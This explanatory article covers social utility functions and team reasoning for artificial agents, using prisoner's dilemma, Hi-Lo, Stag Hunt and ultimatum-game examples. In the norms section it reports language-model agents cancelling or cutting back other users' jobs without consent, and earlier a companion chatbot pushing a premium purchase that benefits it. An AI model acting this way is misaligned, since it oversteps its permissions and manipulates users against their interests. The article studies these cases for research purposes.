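# Socially rational artificial agents: social utility functions and team reasoning

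## Games, payoffs and two ways of being socially rational

Socially rational artificial agents are computer programs that share tasks with people in the way people commonly do with one another. People who depend on each other's choices often give up some personal gain for a fairer or better joint result, and they often coordinate when they can't work out what to do from self-interest alone. Economists, psychologists and philosophers study this behaviour with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what several parties do.

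Suppose two researchers share a laboratory, and at the end of the day each can tidy half of it or go home. Each starts with 1 point. Tidying takes 4 points' worth of effort, and each tidy half gives both researchers 3 points the next morning. If both tidy, each ends with 1 + 3 + 3 − 4 = 3. If only one does, that one ends with 1 + 3 − 4 = 0 and the other with 1 + 3 = 4. Whatever the colleague does, a researcher who tidies loses 4 points and gains 3, so two researchers who care only about their own points will both go home. Each then ends with 1 point, although each would have had 3 if both had tidied.

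Game theorists call such a situation a game. It consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan of action, which in the laboratory is a single choice. The points are material payoffs, meaning what each player receives under the rules of the game, before taking into account anyone's attitude to it.

A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff available, given the strategies the others choose. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others', so no player gains by deviating alone. In symbols, for two players with payoffs u₁ and u₂, the pair (a\*, b\*) is a Nash equilibrium if u₁(a\*, b\*) ≥ u₁(a, b\*) for every strategy a of the first player, and u₂(a\*, b\*) ≥ u₂(a\*, b) for every strategy b of the second.

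The concept of equilibrium is central because of an argument by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Gold and Colman (2018) restate in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*. Suppose that a game has exactly one rational solution and that the players have common knowledge of their rationality, meaning that all are rational, all know it, all know that the others know it, and so on. Each player can then foresee what the other will do and, being rational, will choose a best reply. The solution must therefore be an equilibrium. But an equilibrium is not necessarily the rational solution, since a game may have several equilibria and nothing to single one out.

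An outcome is payoff-dominant if it gives every player more than any other outcome does. Pareto dominance is a weaker relation. One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it leaves at least one player better off and nobody worse off. In the laboratory, joint tidying Pareto-dominates joint neglect, but it is not payoff-dominant, because a researcher who leaves the work to the colleague gets 4.

### Four games

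Much of the argument about social rationality relies on four small games. Three are symmetric and give each player two options, so four numbers define each of those three. The table shows a player's payoff for each combination of their own choice and the other player's.

| Game | Both choose the first option (R) | First option against second (S) | Second option against first (T) | Both choose the second option (P) |
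|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (C or D) | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Hi-Lo (Hi or Lo) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Aumann's Stag Hunt (C or D) | 9 | 0 | 8 | 7 |

The example used here is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate (C) or defect (D). Defecting earns one point more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so it is always the best reply, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. The prediction is the same for any payoffs with T > R > P > S, where T (the temptation) is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, and S for cooperating against a defector. If 2R > T + S as well, mutual cooperation gives the largest total. Many researchers, including Gold and Colman, set T at 5 instead of the 4 used here. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which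 tests language models on 38 games, also uses 5.

Many people cooperate anyway. *Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) puts the usual share at 40 to 50 per cent when strangers play once, anonymously and for money. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared eight versions of the game and found rates from 28 to 64 per cent, depending on the payoffs and on who took part. In the two versions whose payoffs were closest in proportion to 4, 3, 1 and 0, between 38 and 64 per cent of players cooperated. The most robust result was that cooperation rose with the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. Players who cared only about their own money would have defected in all eight versions, whatever the size of that gain.

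In Hi-Lo, two players each choose Hi or Lo without consulting the other. They get 2 each if both choose Hi, 1 each if both choose Lo, and nothing if their choices differ. (Hi, Hi) is payoff-dominant, but (Lo, Lo) is also an equilibrium, since a player who expects the other to choose Lo does best to choose Lo. Standard theory predicts one of the two equilibria but gives no reason to prefer the better one. Gold and Colman describe this difficulty as a vicious circle, because each player has a reason to choose Hi only if they have reason to expect the other, who is in the same position, to choose Hi.

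Perfectly rational players cannot justify choosing Hi by treating the other player's choice as a coin toss. On that assumption, Hi is worth 1 on average and Lo one half, but the other player can follow the same argument and will then choose Hi with certainty, which contradicts the assumption. Imperfectly rational players might well reason this way, and theories of imperfect rationality do predict Hi, but Gold and Sugden find it unsatisfactory to need such a theory for so transparent a game. In experiments, the overwhelming majority of ordinary players choose Hi, even when the options have neutral labels. The body of evidence is small, as *Testing team reasoning* notes, but consistent.

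The Stag Hunt goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who imagined hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, while each is tempted to chase a hare alone. The version in the table comes from the game theorist Robert Aumann. If both hunt the stag (C), each gets 9, and this outcome is payoff-dominant. A hunter who leaves for a hare (D) gets 8 if the other stays with the stag and 7 if both leave, perhaps because they may chase the same hare. A hunter left alone with the stag gets nothing. Both (C, C) and (D, D) are equilibria, so the theory again doesn't determine which one to choose, but this time the worse equilibrium is safer. If p is the probability that the other hunter cooperates, C yields 9p on average and D yields 8p + 7(1 − p), so C is better only when p is above 7/8. Game theorists call D risk-dominant here because it is the best reply to a partner who is equally likely to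 choose C or D.

Without communication, people mostly take the safe option. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, multiplied Aumann's payoffs by ten and found that only 29 per cent of choices were cooperative. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, combined data from eight earlier Stag Hunt experiments with a new one of their own. Fewer people chose the stag when doing so required more confidence in their partner. The highest confidence threshold in the earlier experiments was 7/8.

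Aumann argued that a promise to cooperate should carry no weight in this game, because every hunter wants the other to choose C and so has a motive to promise C whatever they plan to do. But when one player in each of Charness's pairs first sent a non-binding written message, the cooperative share rose to 91 per cent. The results in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) were closer to Aumann's view. The payoffs were in the proportions 10, 9, 7 and 0, and both players could announce their intentions. When both announced cooperation, both followed through only 25 per cent of the time.

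In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to divide 10 units either 8/2 or 5/5, with the first share going to the proposer. The responder can accept the division or reject it, in which case both get nothing. A responder who wants only material gain accepts 2 rather than 0, and a proposer who foresees this offers 8/2. The game has another Nash equilibrium, in which the responder plans to reject 8/2 and the proposer therefore offers 5/5. Game theorists usually discard it because a responder who faced the 8/2 offer would lose by carrying out the plan, so the standard prediction is that the proposer offers 8/2 and the responder accepts. In experiments, however, proposers generally offer 5/5, and responders often reject 8/2, giving up 2 units to deprive the proposer of 8.

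### Two explanations

Economists most often explain these departures by what people value. In a payoff transformation, players replace the material payoffs with utilities that take in other concerns, such as the partner's payoff, a dislike of unequal shares or a wish to return kindness. Each player then looks for a best reply as an individual, exactly as before. Gold and Colman use a simple version, a weighted average:

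utility = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × other's payoff

With w = 0 the player is purely self-interested. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player who cooperates instead of defecting loses 1 and gives the other player 3, whatever the other does. Cooperation therefore raises utility when 3w is greater than 1 − w, or when w is above 1/4. Someone who gives the partner's points more than a third of the weight of their own has reason to cooperate even with a defector. Gold and Colman write that equal weights turn the dilemma into a Hi-Lo game, in which mutual defection is still a second equilibrium. That would require T + S to be less than 2P, which is true of neither their payoffs nor the ones used here.

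A model of this kind can fit how much people cooperate but fail to predict how they respond to a change in the game. In *Unrewarded Cooperation*, Konovalov, Luzyanin and Popov (2025) ran a social dilemma in which neither cooperation nor defection paid more, and a large share of participants cooperated. Charness and Rabin's (2002) well-known model of social preferences accounted for the high rate but not for the drop in cooperation when the payoffs changed, so Konovalov and colleagues had to generalise it.

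Hi-Lo is harder for this approach because the two players receive the same amount in every outcome. Any weighted average of their payoffs is that same amount, so both equilibria remain. In the Stag Hunt, the weights make cooperation easier but don't guarantee it. With w = 1/2, a mismatch is worth 4 to each player, and the confidence a player needs that the other will choose C before choosing it too falls from 7/8 to 3/8. Joint defection is still an equilibrium, so two players who expect each other to defect will do so.

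In the rival explanation, an agency transformation, players treat the group as the unit that chooses. Gold and Sugden describe this as a move from asking "What should I do?" to asking "What should we do?" In Hi-Lo, the second question is easy to answer because (Hi, Hi) is the best pair of choices, and each player then does their part in it. This is usually called team reasoning. Karpus and Gold (2016) stress in *Team Reasoning* that it is more than a new set of payoff numbers, since in Hi-Lo the team's ranking of the outcomes already matches each player's own. An individual reasoner needs a forecast of the other player's choice to compare Hi with Lo, while a team reasoner compares whole pairs of choices.

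Team reasoning still needs some view of what is good for the group, so Gold and Colman count a change of preferences as part of it, alongside the change of agency. That view matters a great deal in the ultimatum game, where a team that adds up its members' payoffs has no reason to prefer 5/5 to 8/2, since both total 10, and ranks rejection last. Rejecting an offer of 2 units is much easier to explain if the responder minds the unequal shares or resents the offer. Researchers still disagree about whether some less familiar payoff transformation could replace team reasoning in Hi-Lo.

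### Where utility enters a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its choices by trial and error. At each step the program registers the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the program's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so as to raise the total reward it can expect over time. For a simple game played again and again, the program can keep an estimate Q(a) of what each action a is worth and correct it after every play:

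Q(a) ← Q(a) + η × (r − Q(a))

Here r is the reward just received, and η, a number between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries another. Developers also use reinforcement learning on language models by scoring their responses and adjusting them so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

The designer chooses how to compute the reward r, and can use a utility function to do so. If r is the program's own material payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, defection earns a point more than cooperation against any partner, and the program's estimates come to favour it. If r is instead the weighted average with w = 1/2, cooperation earns 3 or 2 where defection earns 2 or 1, and the same learning rule leads to cooperation. In Hi-Lo the substitution leaves the rewards unchanged. Lo still earns more for a program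 whose partner chooses Lo more than two times in three, and two such programs can settle on (Lo, Lo) and remain there. To build in an agency transformation, the designer would have to change something other than the reward, for example by having the program estimate the value of pairs of actions and then carry out its own half of the best pair.

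## Setting out the payoffs that the rules determine

A designer who wants an agent to weigh its partner's interests must first write down the material payoffs to both the agent and its partner.

Game theorists can build this description in layers. A game form consists of a set of players N, a set of actions Aᵢ for each player i, a set of possible outcomes X, and a function o that assigns an outcome to every combination of actions. It contains no payoffs. A material game adds a function mᵢ for each player, which gives that player's material payoff for every combination. A motivational game adds a second function, uᵢ, which measures how much the player values each combination, all things considered. The material payoffs are the objective component of a player's preferences, and the terms and weights that convert them into uᵢ are the subjective component. For a purely self-interested player,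 uᵢ and mᵢ are the same.

In the ultimatum game, the proposer can offer 8/2 or 5/5. The responder needs a plan that covers both offers and has four to choose from: accept both, reject both, accept only 8/2, or accept only 5/5. The eight combinations lead to three outcomes: either of the two divisions, or no deal. The game form specifies these actions, plans and outcomes. The material game adds the amounts, which are given in the instructions. The motivational game also represents whether the responder minds getting the smaller share. Suppose the responder counts every unit by which the proposer is ahead as a loss of half a unit. Accepting 8/2 is then worth 2 − 3 = −1, and rejecting it is worth 0. The responder does better to reject 8/2, so a self-interested proposer who knows this will offer 5/5, although the rules and the money are unchanged.

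Because uᵢ ranks combinations of actions and not just outcomes, it can also depend on how an outcome came about. The responder gets nothing after rejecting either 8/2 or 5/5, so a utility that depends only on the outcome must give both rejections the same value. A responder who takes satisfaction in punishing a mean offer values rejecting 8/2 more highly.

### Why keep the two apart

Many game theorists would skip the material game. In standard theory, utilities represent a player's preferences, which cover everything the player cares about. Economists often infer these preferences from choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes this method, known as revealed preference. On this view, a responder who rejects 8/2 has shown that they preferred rejecting the offer to accepting it, so 2 was never their payoff and their choice is consistent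 with the theory. Likewise, two researchers who tidy the laboratory out of regard for each other may not be in a prisoner's dilemma at all.

Best replies must come from uᵢ, as the objection says. But if a theorist infers utilities from each new choice, those utilities will always fit that choice and so predict nothing. With a separate record of the material payoffs, a researcher can estimate someone's weights in one game, change the amounts of money and predict what the same person will do next. Charness and Rabin's model failed such a test when Konovalov and colleagues changed the payoffs in their social dilemma. Keeping material payoffs separate from utilities also helps designers, who can choose a program's subjective component but often not the rules of the task. When a collaboration goes badly, they need to know whether that component or the rules are at fault.

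The boundary can be hard to draw. In the laboratory, tidying took "4 points' worth of effort", which mixes the two components. The rules may fix how many minutes tidying takes, but how many points those minutes are worth depends on the researcher. One remedy is to leave the material payoff as a list of quantities. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) describes a commuting game in which two people travel to the same place by taxi or train. A taxi costs 20 and takes 10 units of time, and the two split the fare if both choose it. The train costs each passenger 5 and takes 30 units of time.

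Let v be the money a commuter would give up to save one unit of time. A shared taxi then costs each commuter 10 + 10v in all, a taxi alone 20 + 10v, and the train 5 + 30v. If v is below 1/4 for both commuters, each prefers the train whatever the other does, and if it is above 3/4 for both, each prefers the taxi. If v is between 1/4 and 3/4 for both, each prefers the taxi only if the other takes it too. The commute is then a Stag Hunt, with the shared taxi as the stag and the train as the safe choice. The same material game therefore gives three different motivational games, depending on v.

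Rădulescu and colleagues also distinguish people who judge each trip on its own, because they must never be late, from people who judge the average, because they have a monthly budget. The same issue arises with fairness, since partners who take turns getting 8 and 2 are unequal every day but equal over the month. A designer therefore has to choose the period over which to compare payoffs before adding any term for unequal shares.

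### What goes in the machine's cell

In a table of material payoffs, the entries for two people are obvious, but the entry for a program is much less so because a program has no use for money. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, ask readers to imagine a driver in heavy traffic who can let in a car from a side road, and then to imagine that the car is driving itself with no passengers. Giving way saves time for anyone in the car, but if the car is empty, it is hard to say who gains.

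Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, reviewed the instructions of 160 behavioural studies in which people played with machines. Of these, 132 did not tell participants what happened to the machine's earnings. The machine itself "earned" the money in 14 studies, an uninvolved person received it in seven, nobody received it in five, and the programmer received it in only two. People treat a machine differently depending on who benefits, so these studies do not all examine the same material game.

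The choice matters just as much for the machine's own decisions. Suppose one of the two researchers goes home every evening and leaves a robot to tidy that researcher's half of the laboratory. The researcher who stays has the same payoffs as before. The robot's owner still starts with 1 point and gets 3 for each tidy half, but spends no effort. Tidying uses 2 units of the robot's battery charge.

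| Entry | Both tidy | Only the researcher tidies | Only the robot tidies | Neither tidies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's payoff | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Robot: no payoff of its own | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot: its owner's payoff | 7 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Robot: battery charge | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

If the robot has no payoff of its own and gives equal weight to both entries, it serves only the researcher's interests. Tidying raises the researcher's payoff by 3 whatever the researcher does, so the robot tidies. A robot with the attitude of the ultimatum responder above instead loses half a point for each point by which the researcher is ahead. Its own entry is always 0, so it can narrow the gap only by keeping the researcher's payoff down. When the researcher goes home, tidying is worth −2 to the robot and leaving the mess is worth −0.5, so it perversely leaves the mess.

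If the entry is the owner's payoff, tidying gives each of the two people 3 more points, and the robot should tidy under either attitude. But the designer now has to decide whether the robot should ask the researcher for help, which affects how the payoff is distributed. If the robot works alone, both people end with 4. If the researcher helps, the total rises from 8 to 10, but the owner gets 7 and the researcher 3.

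Battery charge is easy to measure, but there is no natural way to convert it into points. With equal weights, the robot gives up 2 units of charge to bring the researcher 3 points, so it tidies. If the engineer had measured charge in units half as large, the robot would have to give up 4 units for the same 3 points, and it would stay on its dock. Energy and time are still worth recording, and a designer can enter them as costs to the person who pays for them.

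The payoff of the person or firm behind the machine is therefore usually the best entry. But when an assistant works only with its own user, both entries are the same number, as in Hi-Lo, so neither a weighted average nor a dislike of unequal shares can change its choices unless a third party's interests are at stake. That third party may be the company behind the assistant. Von Schenk and colleagues note that companies usually collect what commercial machines earn, and that many don't disclose this. When they asked the companion chatbot Replika whether to buy its premium version, it encouraged the purchase and indicated that it would benefit personally.

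### The designer's objective and the agent's reward

Reinforcement learning has a related distinction. A designer has some objective by which to judge an agent's behaviour, and the agent learns from a reward. Designers usually make the two identical, but they don't have to. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define the optimal reward as the one that leads the agent to do best by the designer's objective:

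r\* = the reward function r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of everything the agent observes and does while learning from r, F is the designer's score for that history, and E is the average over the environments the agent might face. The candidate rewards include a copy of the designer's objective, so the best reward does at least as well as that copy.

A program can do better at an objective when its reward function also favours something else. Singh and colleagues placed a program on a grid of 36 squares with two boxes in the corners. Food was available only in closed boxes and escaped unless the program ate it immediately after opening the lid. The objective was the amount eaten. Out of 54,000 reward functions, the best one also favoured opening boxes, although opening a box did not count as eating. Programs that learned from it ran back and forth between the boxes. Programs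 that learned from the best reward function based only on eating mostly waited beside one box and ate less.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, trace such gains to the agent's limitations. In one experiment, a simulated bird looked for worms that it could see only when it was on top of them. When rewarded only for eating, it ate fewer than one worm in 100,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate about 600. When rewarded mainly for actions it had not tried recently, it ate about 7,450. An agent that could remember where it had already looked ate about 11,530. In another experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a few steps ahead. Once it could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach a worm from anywhere, no other reward improved on the designer's own. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that this holds for unlimited agents in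 general.

The objective reward measures what the designer wants, which need not be anyone's material payoff. If the designer wants fair collaboration for its own sake, a fairness term belongs in both the objective reward and the reward the agent learns from. A designer who wants only a high joint output may still add the term to the agent's reward because it helps a limited agent to learn, but should drop it if the agent produces as much without it.

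### One agent for each user

When several people delegate a task, a designer must also choose how many people's payoffs each agent should pursue. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a coordinator, one language-model agent serving everyone, with teams in which each user has their own agent. They wrote 77 scenarios in which users' requests compete for something scarce, and usually ran each 20 times per arrangement. In the first of four settings, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text by which providers meter language models. In the others, programmers share a queue for merging code before a release, patients share a clinic's full calendar, and groups share a food order or a booking. The table gives averages for two of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The agents in the teams shown could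 message each other.

| Measure (per cent) | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget: share of the best achievable job value | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merge queue: share of the best achievable release value | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic: urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

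In the group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured one user's particular request about twice as often as a team did. Without messages, the teams' scores on the token budget fell to 7 per cent for Opus 5 and 2 per cent for Sonnet 5. But in the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams did better without messages than with them.

A coordinator also reads every request in one place, so these gaps don't show that pursuing one user's payoff causes the damage. Much of the trouble came from agents that did nothing or didn't have the messages they needed in view. As token-budget teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In the group orders, agents almost always sent the crucial message, but the agent that placed the order had it in view only 47 to 67 per cent of the time.

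In a more informative version of the merge queue, the researchers told every agent the release manager's order of priority and added a team leader who began by dropping the last item. With both models, these teams reached 97 per cent of the best value, more than the coordinator did. Opus 5 teams that knew the order did about as well without a leader. The agents still worked for separate users, but they now shared an explicit ranking. This test had only five runs of each of three scenarios. Paliskara and colleagues suggest, but did not try, training agents to consider the welfare of other agents and their users.

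### Norms in place of weights

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would question the whole approach. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, that they can't always trade those values off at a fixed rate, and that preferences change with time and context. A reward function may therefore fail to capture even one person's values, and adding up several people's preferences makes the problem worse. They propose that an AI system should instead follow norms that suit its social role and that the people concerned have agreed on. A patient's booking assistant would then follow the rule that urgent cases go first, without calculating how much another patient's wait should count.

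The clinic in *Worse Together* offers some support for this. The most effective remedy there was a set of procedural instructions, such as booking before ending the call and not offering urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit. These raised the Opus 5 teams' success from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent without any weights on payoffs. The token budget is a harder case for social utilities. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, according to an AI judge whose counts the researchers did not check against human judgement. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so an agent that maximises the sum of everyone's payoffs would have a reason to interfere, even though an ordinary workplace norm forbids it.

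A defender of social utilities can accept such norms as limits on what an agent may do and use the utility to choose among the remaining actions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves allow for learning a reward in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values, and splitting a taxi fare or a token budget may well be one. Norms also leave gaps, since a rule against cancelling a colleague's job doesn't determine whose job should run first. The defender could also write the norm into uᵢ, which can penalise actions as well as outcomes. But a large enough gain would then outweigh any finite penalty, so a fixed prohibition is the safer way to stop an agent from cancelling other people's work.

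## Adding concern for how payoffs are distributed

Once the material payoffs are recorded, the designer can choose the terms that turn each mᵢ into a uᵢ. The simplest are distributive terms, which depend only on how much each agent receives.

### A fixed weight on the partner's payoff

Psychologists call the weight a person puts on another's payoff, relative to their own, a social value orientation. For two players i and j, the formula is linear:

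uᵢ = a × mᵢ + b × mⱼ

An individualistic person has a = 1 and b = 0, and an altruistic person has a = 0 and b = 1. A cooperative person has a = b = 1 and wants the largest total payoff. A competitive person has a = 1 and b = −1 and wants the largest lead over the other person. The weighted average in the earlier examples is the same formula with a = 1 − w and b = w.

The weakness of this formula is that b never changes sign. If a = 1, a responder who rejects 8/2 must value acceptance, 2 + 8b, at less than 0, so b is below −1/4. Such a person would never give money away. Yet in the dictator game, where one player divides a sum and the other has no say, dictators give away about 20 per cent on average. Fehr and Charness (2024) point out in their review, *Social Preferences*, that the same people pay to help others in some games and pay to hurt them in others. A fixed weight also wrongly predicts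 that a dictator will give everything or nothing, because each unit given away costs the dictator 1 and adds b to the dictator's utility.

### Being behind and being ahead

Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman (1989), in *Social utility and decision making in interpersonal contexts*, let the attitude depend on who has more. They asked people to judge possible outcomes of a dispute with another person. A function with one term for a person's own payoff and separate terms for being behind and being ahead fitted the judgements closely. In simplified form:

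uᵢ = mᵢ + f(mᵢ − mⱼ)

The typical curve f rises steeply as a person catches up with the other and declines gently once the person is ahead. It is convex on both sides, so the first unit of difference matters more than the tenth. The researchers also varied whether the dispute was personal or business and whether the relationship between the two people was positive, neutral or negative. Both strongly changed how people felt about being ahead, but not how they felt about being behind. A designer who measures someone's curve with one partner therefore can't assume that the "ahead" half will hold with another. The curves also come from judgements that people made with nothing at stake.

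Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, replaced the curves with two straight lines. Their model of inequity aversion is now the standard one:

uᵢ = mᵢ − α × max(mⱼ − mᵢ, 0) − β × max(mᵢ − mⱼ, 0)

Here α is the utility i loses for each unit they are behind, and β is the utility they lose for each unit they are ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α. Someone with β = 1/2 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to a poorer partner. At β = 1 they would throw a dollar away just to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible. α has no upper limit. Someone with α = 4 who is behind would pay a dollar to make the other person lose 1.25.

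The formula can be rearranged as uᵢ = (1 + α)mᵢ − αmⱼ for a player who is behind and uᵢ = (1 − β)mᵢ + βmⱼ for one who is ahead. Unlike in a social value orientation, the weight on the partner's payoff changes sign, from negative when the player is behind to positive when the player is ahead, so the same person can reject a low offer and share a windfall.

In the ultimatum game, accepting an 8/2 split leaves the responder 6 units behind the proposer and is worth 2 − 6α, while rejecting it is worth 0. The responder therefore rejects the split if α is above 1/3, as it was for the responder in the previous section, who had α = 1/2.

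A proposer's utility is 8 − 6β if the responder accepts 8/2, and 5 from an equal split. If β is above 1/2, the proposer prefers 5/5 even when the responder would accept anything. If β is lower, the choice depends on q, the proposer's estimate of the probability that the responder will accept 8/2. The expected utility of offering 8/2 is q(8 − 6β), which is more than 5 only if q is above 5/(8 − 6β). For a purely self-interested proposer (β = 0), this threshold is 5/8, so one who thinks that four in ten responders would reject 8/2 offers 5/5.

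If the proposer can offer any share, the responder accepts shares above α/(1 + 2α). This threshold is 20 per cent when α is 1/3 and 30 per cent when α is 3/4, and it never reaches 50 per cent. This fits the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, in which 60 to 80 per cent of offers were between 40 and 50 per cent of the sum and only 3 per cent were below 20 per cent.

A linear dislike of inequality does not fit behaviour in the dictator game. A dictator with β below 1/2 should give nothing, and one with β above 1/2 should give exactly half, but in one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 60 per cent of dictators gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt suggest letting the dislike of being ahead grow faster than the lead itself. With a penalty of (mᵢ − mⱼ)²/24, for instance, a dictator with 10 units gives away 2. But in the typical curve of Loewenstein and colleagues, the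 dislike grows more slowly than the lead, so a dictator would again give either nothing or half.

### Comparing with each person or with the average

For n people, Fehr and Schmidt compare i with every other person and average the results:

uᵢ = mᵢ − (α/(n − 1)) × Σ max(mⱼ − mᵢ, 0) − (β/(n − 1)) × Σ max(mᵢ − mⱼ, 0)

Ockenfels and Bolton (2000), in *ERC*, use a single comparison. In their model people care about their own payoff and about their share of the total, σᵢ = mᵢ/Σm. For any given payoff, they are happiest when that share is 1/n. A simple version is

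uᵢ = mᵢ − k × (σᵢ − 1/n)²

A responder who accepts 8/2 has a share of 0.2 and gets 2 − 0.09k, so rejects if k is above about 22. (When everyone gets nothing, the model sets each share at 1/n.)

The models of Ockenfels and Bolton and of Fehr and Schmidt are much alike with two players but differ with three. If one person has 10 and the others have 19 and 1, that person has no objection in Ockenfels and Bolton's model, because 10 is exactly a third of the total. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, the same person minds being 9 behind one player and 9 ahead of the other. Fehr and Schmidt object that concern for one's relative share can't explain whom people punish. When one member of a group shirks, the members who contributed fall below the average. They could restore their share by fining anyone, but in experiments they fine the shirker.

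Another drawback of a smooth penalty is that it is almost flat close to equality, so a dictator whose utility includes it would always keep slightly more than half. Yet in the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt cite, between 20 and 40 per cent of dictators gave exactly half.

### One exponent for total and equality

Economists have a standard formula for trading off two goods, and some have applied it to the payoffs of two people. Fehr and Charness give this version:

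uᵢ = [(1 − w) × mᵢ^ρ + w × mⱼ^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight w again measures how much i cares about j. The exponent ρ, which can't be above 1, sets the trade-off between a large total and an equal division. At ρ = 1 the formula is the weighted average. As ρ tends to 0, it approaches the product mᵢ^(1−w) × mⱼ^w. As ρ falls without limit, it approaches the smaller of the two payoffs. The form is called constant-elasticity because, for any given ρ, a given percentage change in the amount i must give up per unit j gains changes i's preferred ratio of payoffs by a constant percentage. The table shows the utility of three divisions when w = 1/2.

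| Exponent | 8/2 | 5/5 | 4/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 1 (average) | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| ρ → 0 (product) | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| ρ = −1 | 3.2 | 5 | 4 |
| ρ → −∞ (smaller payoff) | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Someone with ρ close to 0 is indifferent between 8/2 and 4/4, so they would give up 2 of the 10 units to make the payoffs equal. With a lower ρ, they would give up more.

James Andreoni and John Miller tested the form by giving people 8 to 11 dictator games in which the cost of giving varied. *Preferences over Income Distributions*, a survey of such games by Engelmann and Strobel (2007), reports that about 98 per cent of the participants chose consistently. Of these, 47 per cent came closest to pure self-interest, 30 per cent to maximising the smaller payoff and 22 per cent to maximising the total.

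The form never gives the partner's payoff a negative weight, so it can't explain why anyone rejects an 8/2 split. It also handles zero and negative payoffs badly. If ρ is 0 or less, an outcome in which either person gets nothing has a utility of 0, however much the other gets, and negative payoffs have no sensible value. A designer who enters 0 for a robot with no payoff of its own would therefore make every outcome equally good.

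### Setting the models against one another

In two-player games, a person who shares may dislike inequality, care about the poorer party or want a larger total. *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (Engelmann and Strobel, 2004) used three-person games to separate these motives. Students in introductory economics courses in Berlin each chose one of three divisions of money. The experimenters later randomly assigned the students to groups of three and to roles, then carried out person 2's choice. In most games person 2 received the same amount under every option, so self-interest could not affect the choice.

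The table shows five of the games, each played by 30 students. For each option, it gives the payoffs to persons 1, 2 and 3 in German marks, then the percentage of students who chose it. The last four columns show which option each motive favours.

| Game | A | B | C | Inequity aversion | Relative share | Largest total | Best for the poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxation, helping the poorest raises the total | 17, 10, 9 (87%) | 18, 10, 5 (7%) | 19, 10, 1 (7%) | A | C | A | A |
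| Taxation, helping the poorest lowers the total | 21, 12, 3 (40%) | 17, 12, 4 (17%) | 13, 12, 5 (43%) | C | A | A | C |
| Envy | 16, 8, 5 (70%) | 13, 8, 3 (27%) | 10, 8, 1 (3%) | C | B | A | A |
| Rich chooser | 11, 12, 2 (27%) | 8, 12, 3 (20%) | 5, 12, 4 (53%) | A | A | A | C |
| Poor chooser | 14, 4, 5 (60%) | 11, 4, 6 (7%) | 8, 4, 7 (33%) | C | C | A | Any |

In the taxation games, inequity aversion predicted choices much better than the relative share did, but it favoured the same options as concern for the poorest. The two favour different options in the envy game, where an inequity-averse person would take 4 marks from the poorest to take 6 from the richest. Only one student in 30 did so. In another version, option C also paid the chooser more than option A, 9 marks rather than 7. Fehr and Schmidt's model then predicts that everyone, even the purely self-interested, will choose C,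 but 77 per cent chose A.

Engelmann and Strobel then pooled the games and estimated how each motive changed the odds of choosing an option. An extra mark for the poorest person raised the odds by 49 per cent and an extra mark in the total payoff raised them by 11 per cent, while Fehr and Schmidt's measure of inequality had practically no effect. When they left the poorest person's payoff out of the analysis, inequality appeared to matter a lot. Researchers who don't measure concern for the poorest can therefore mistake it for inequity aversion.

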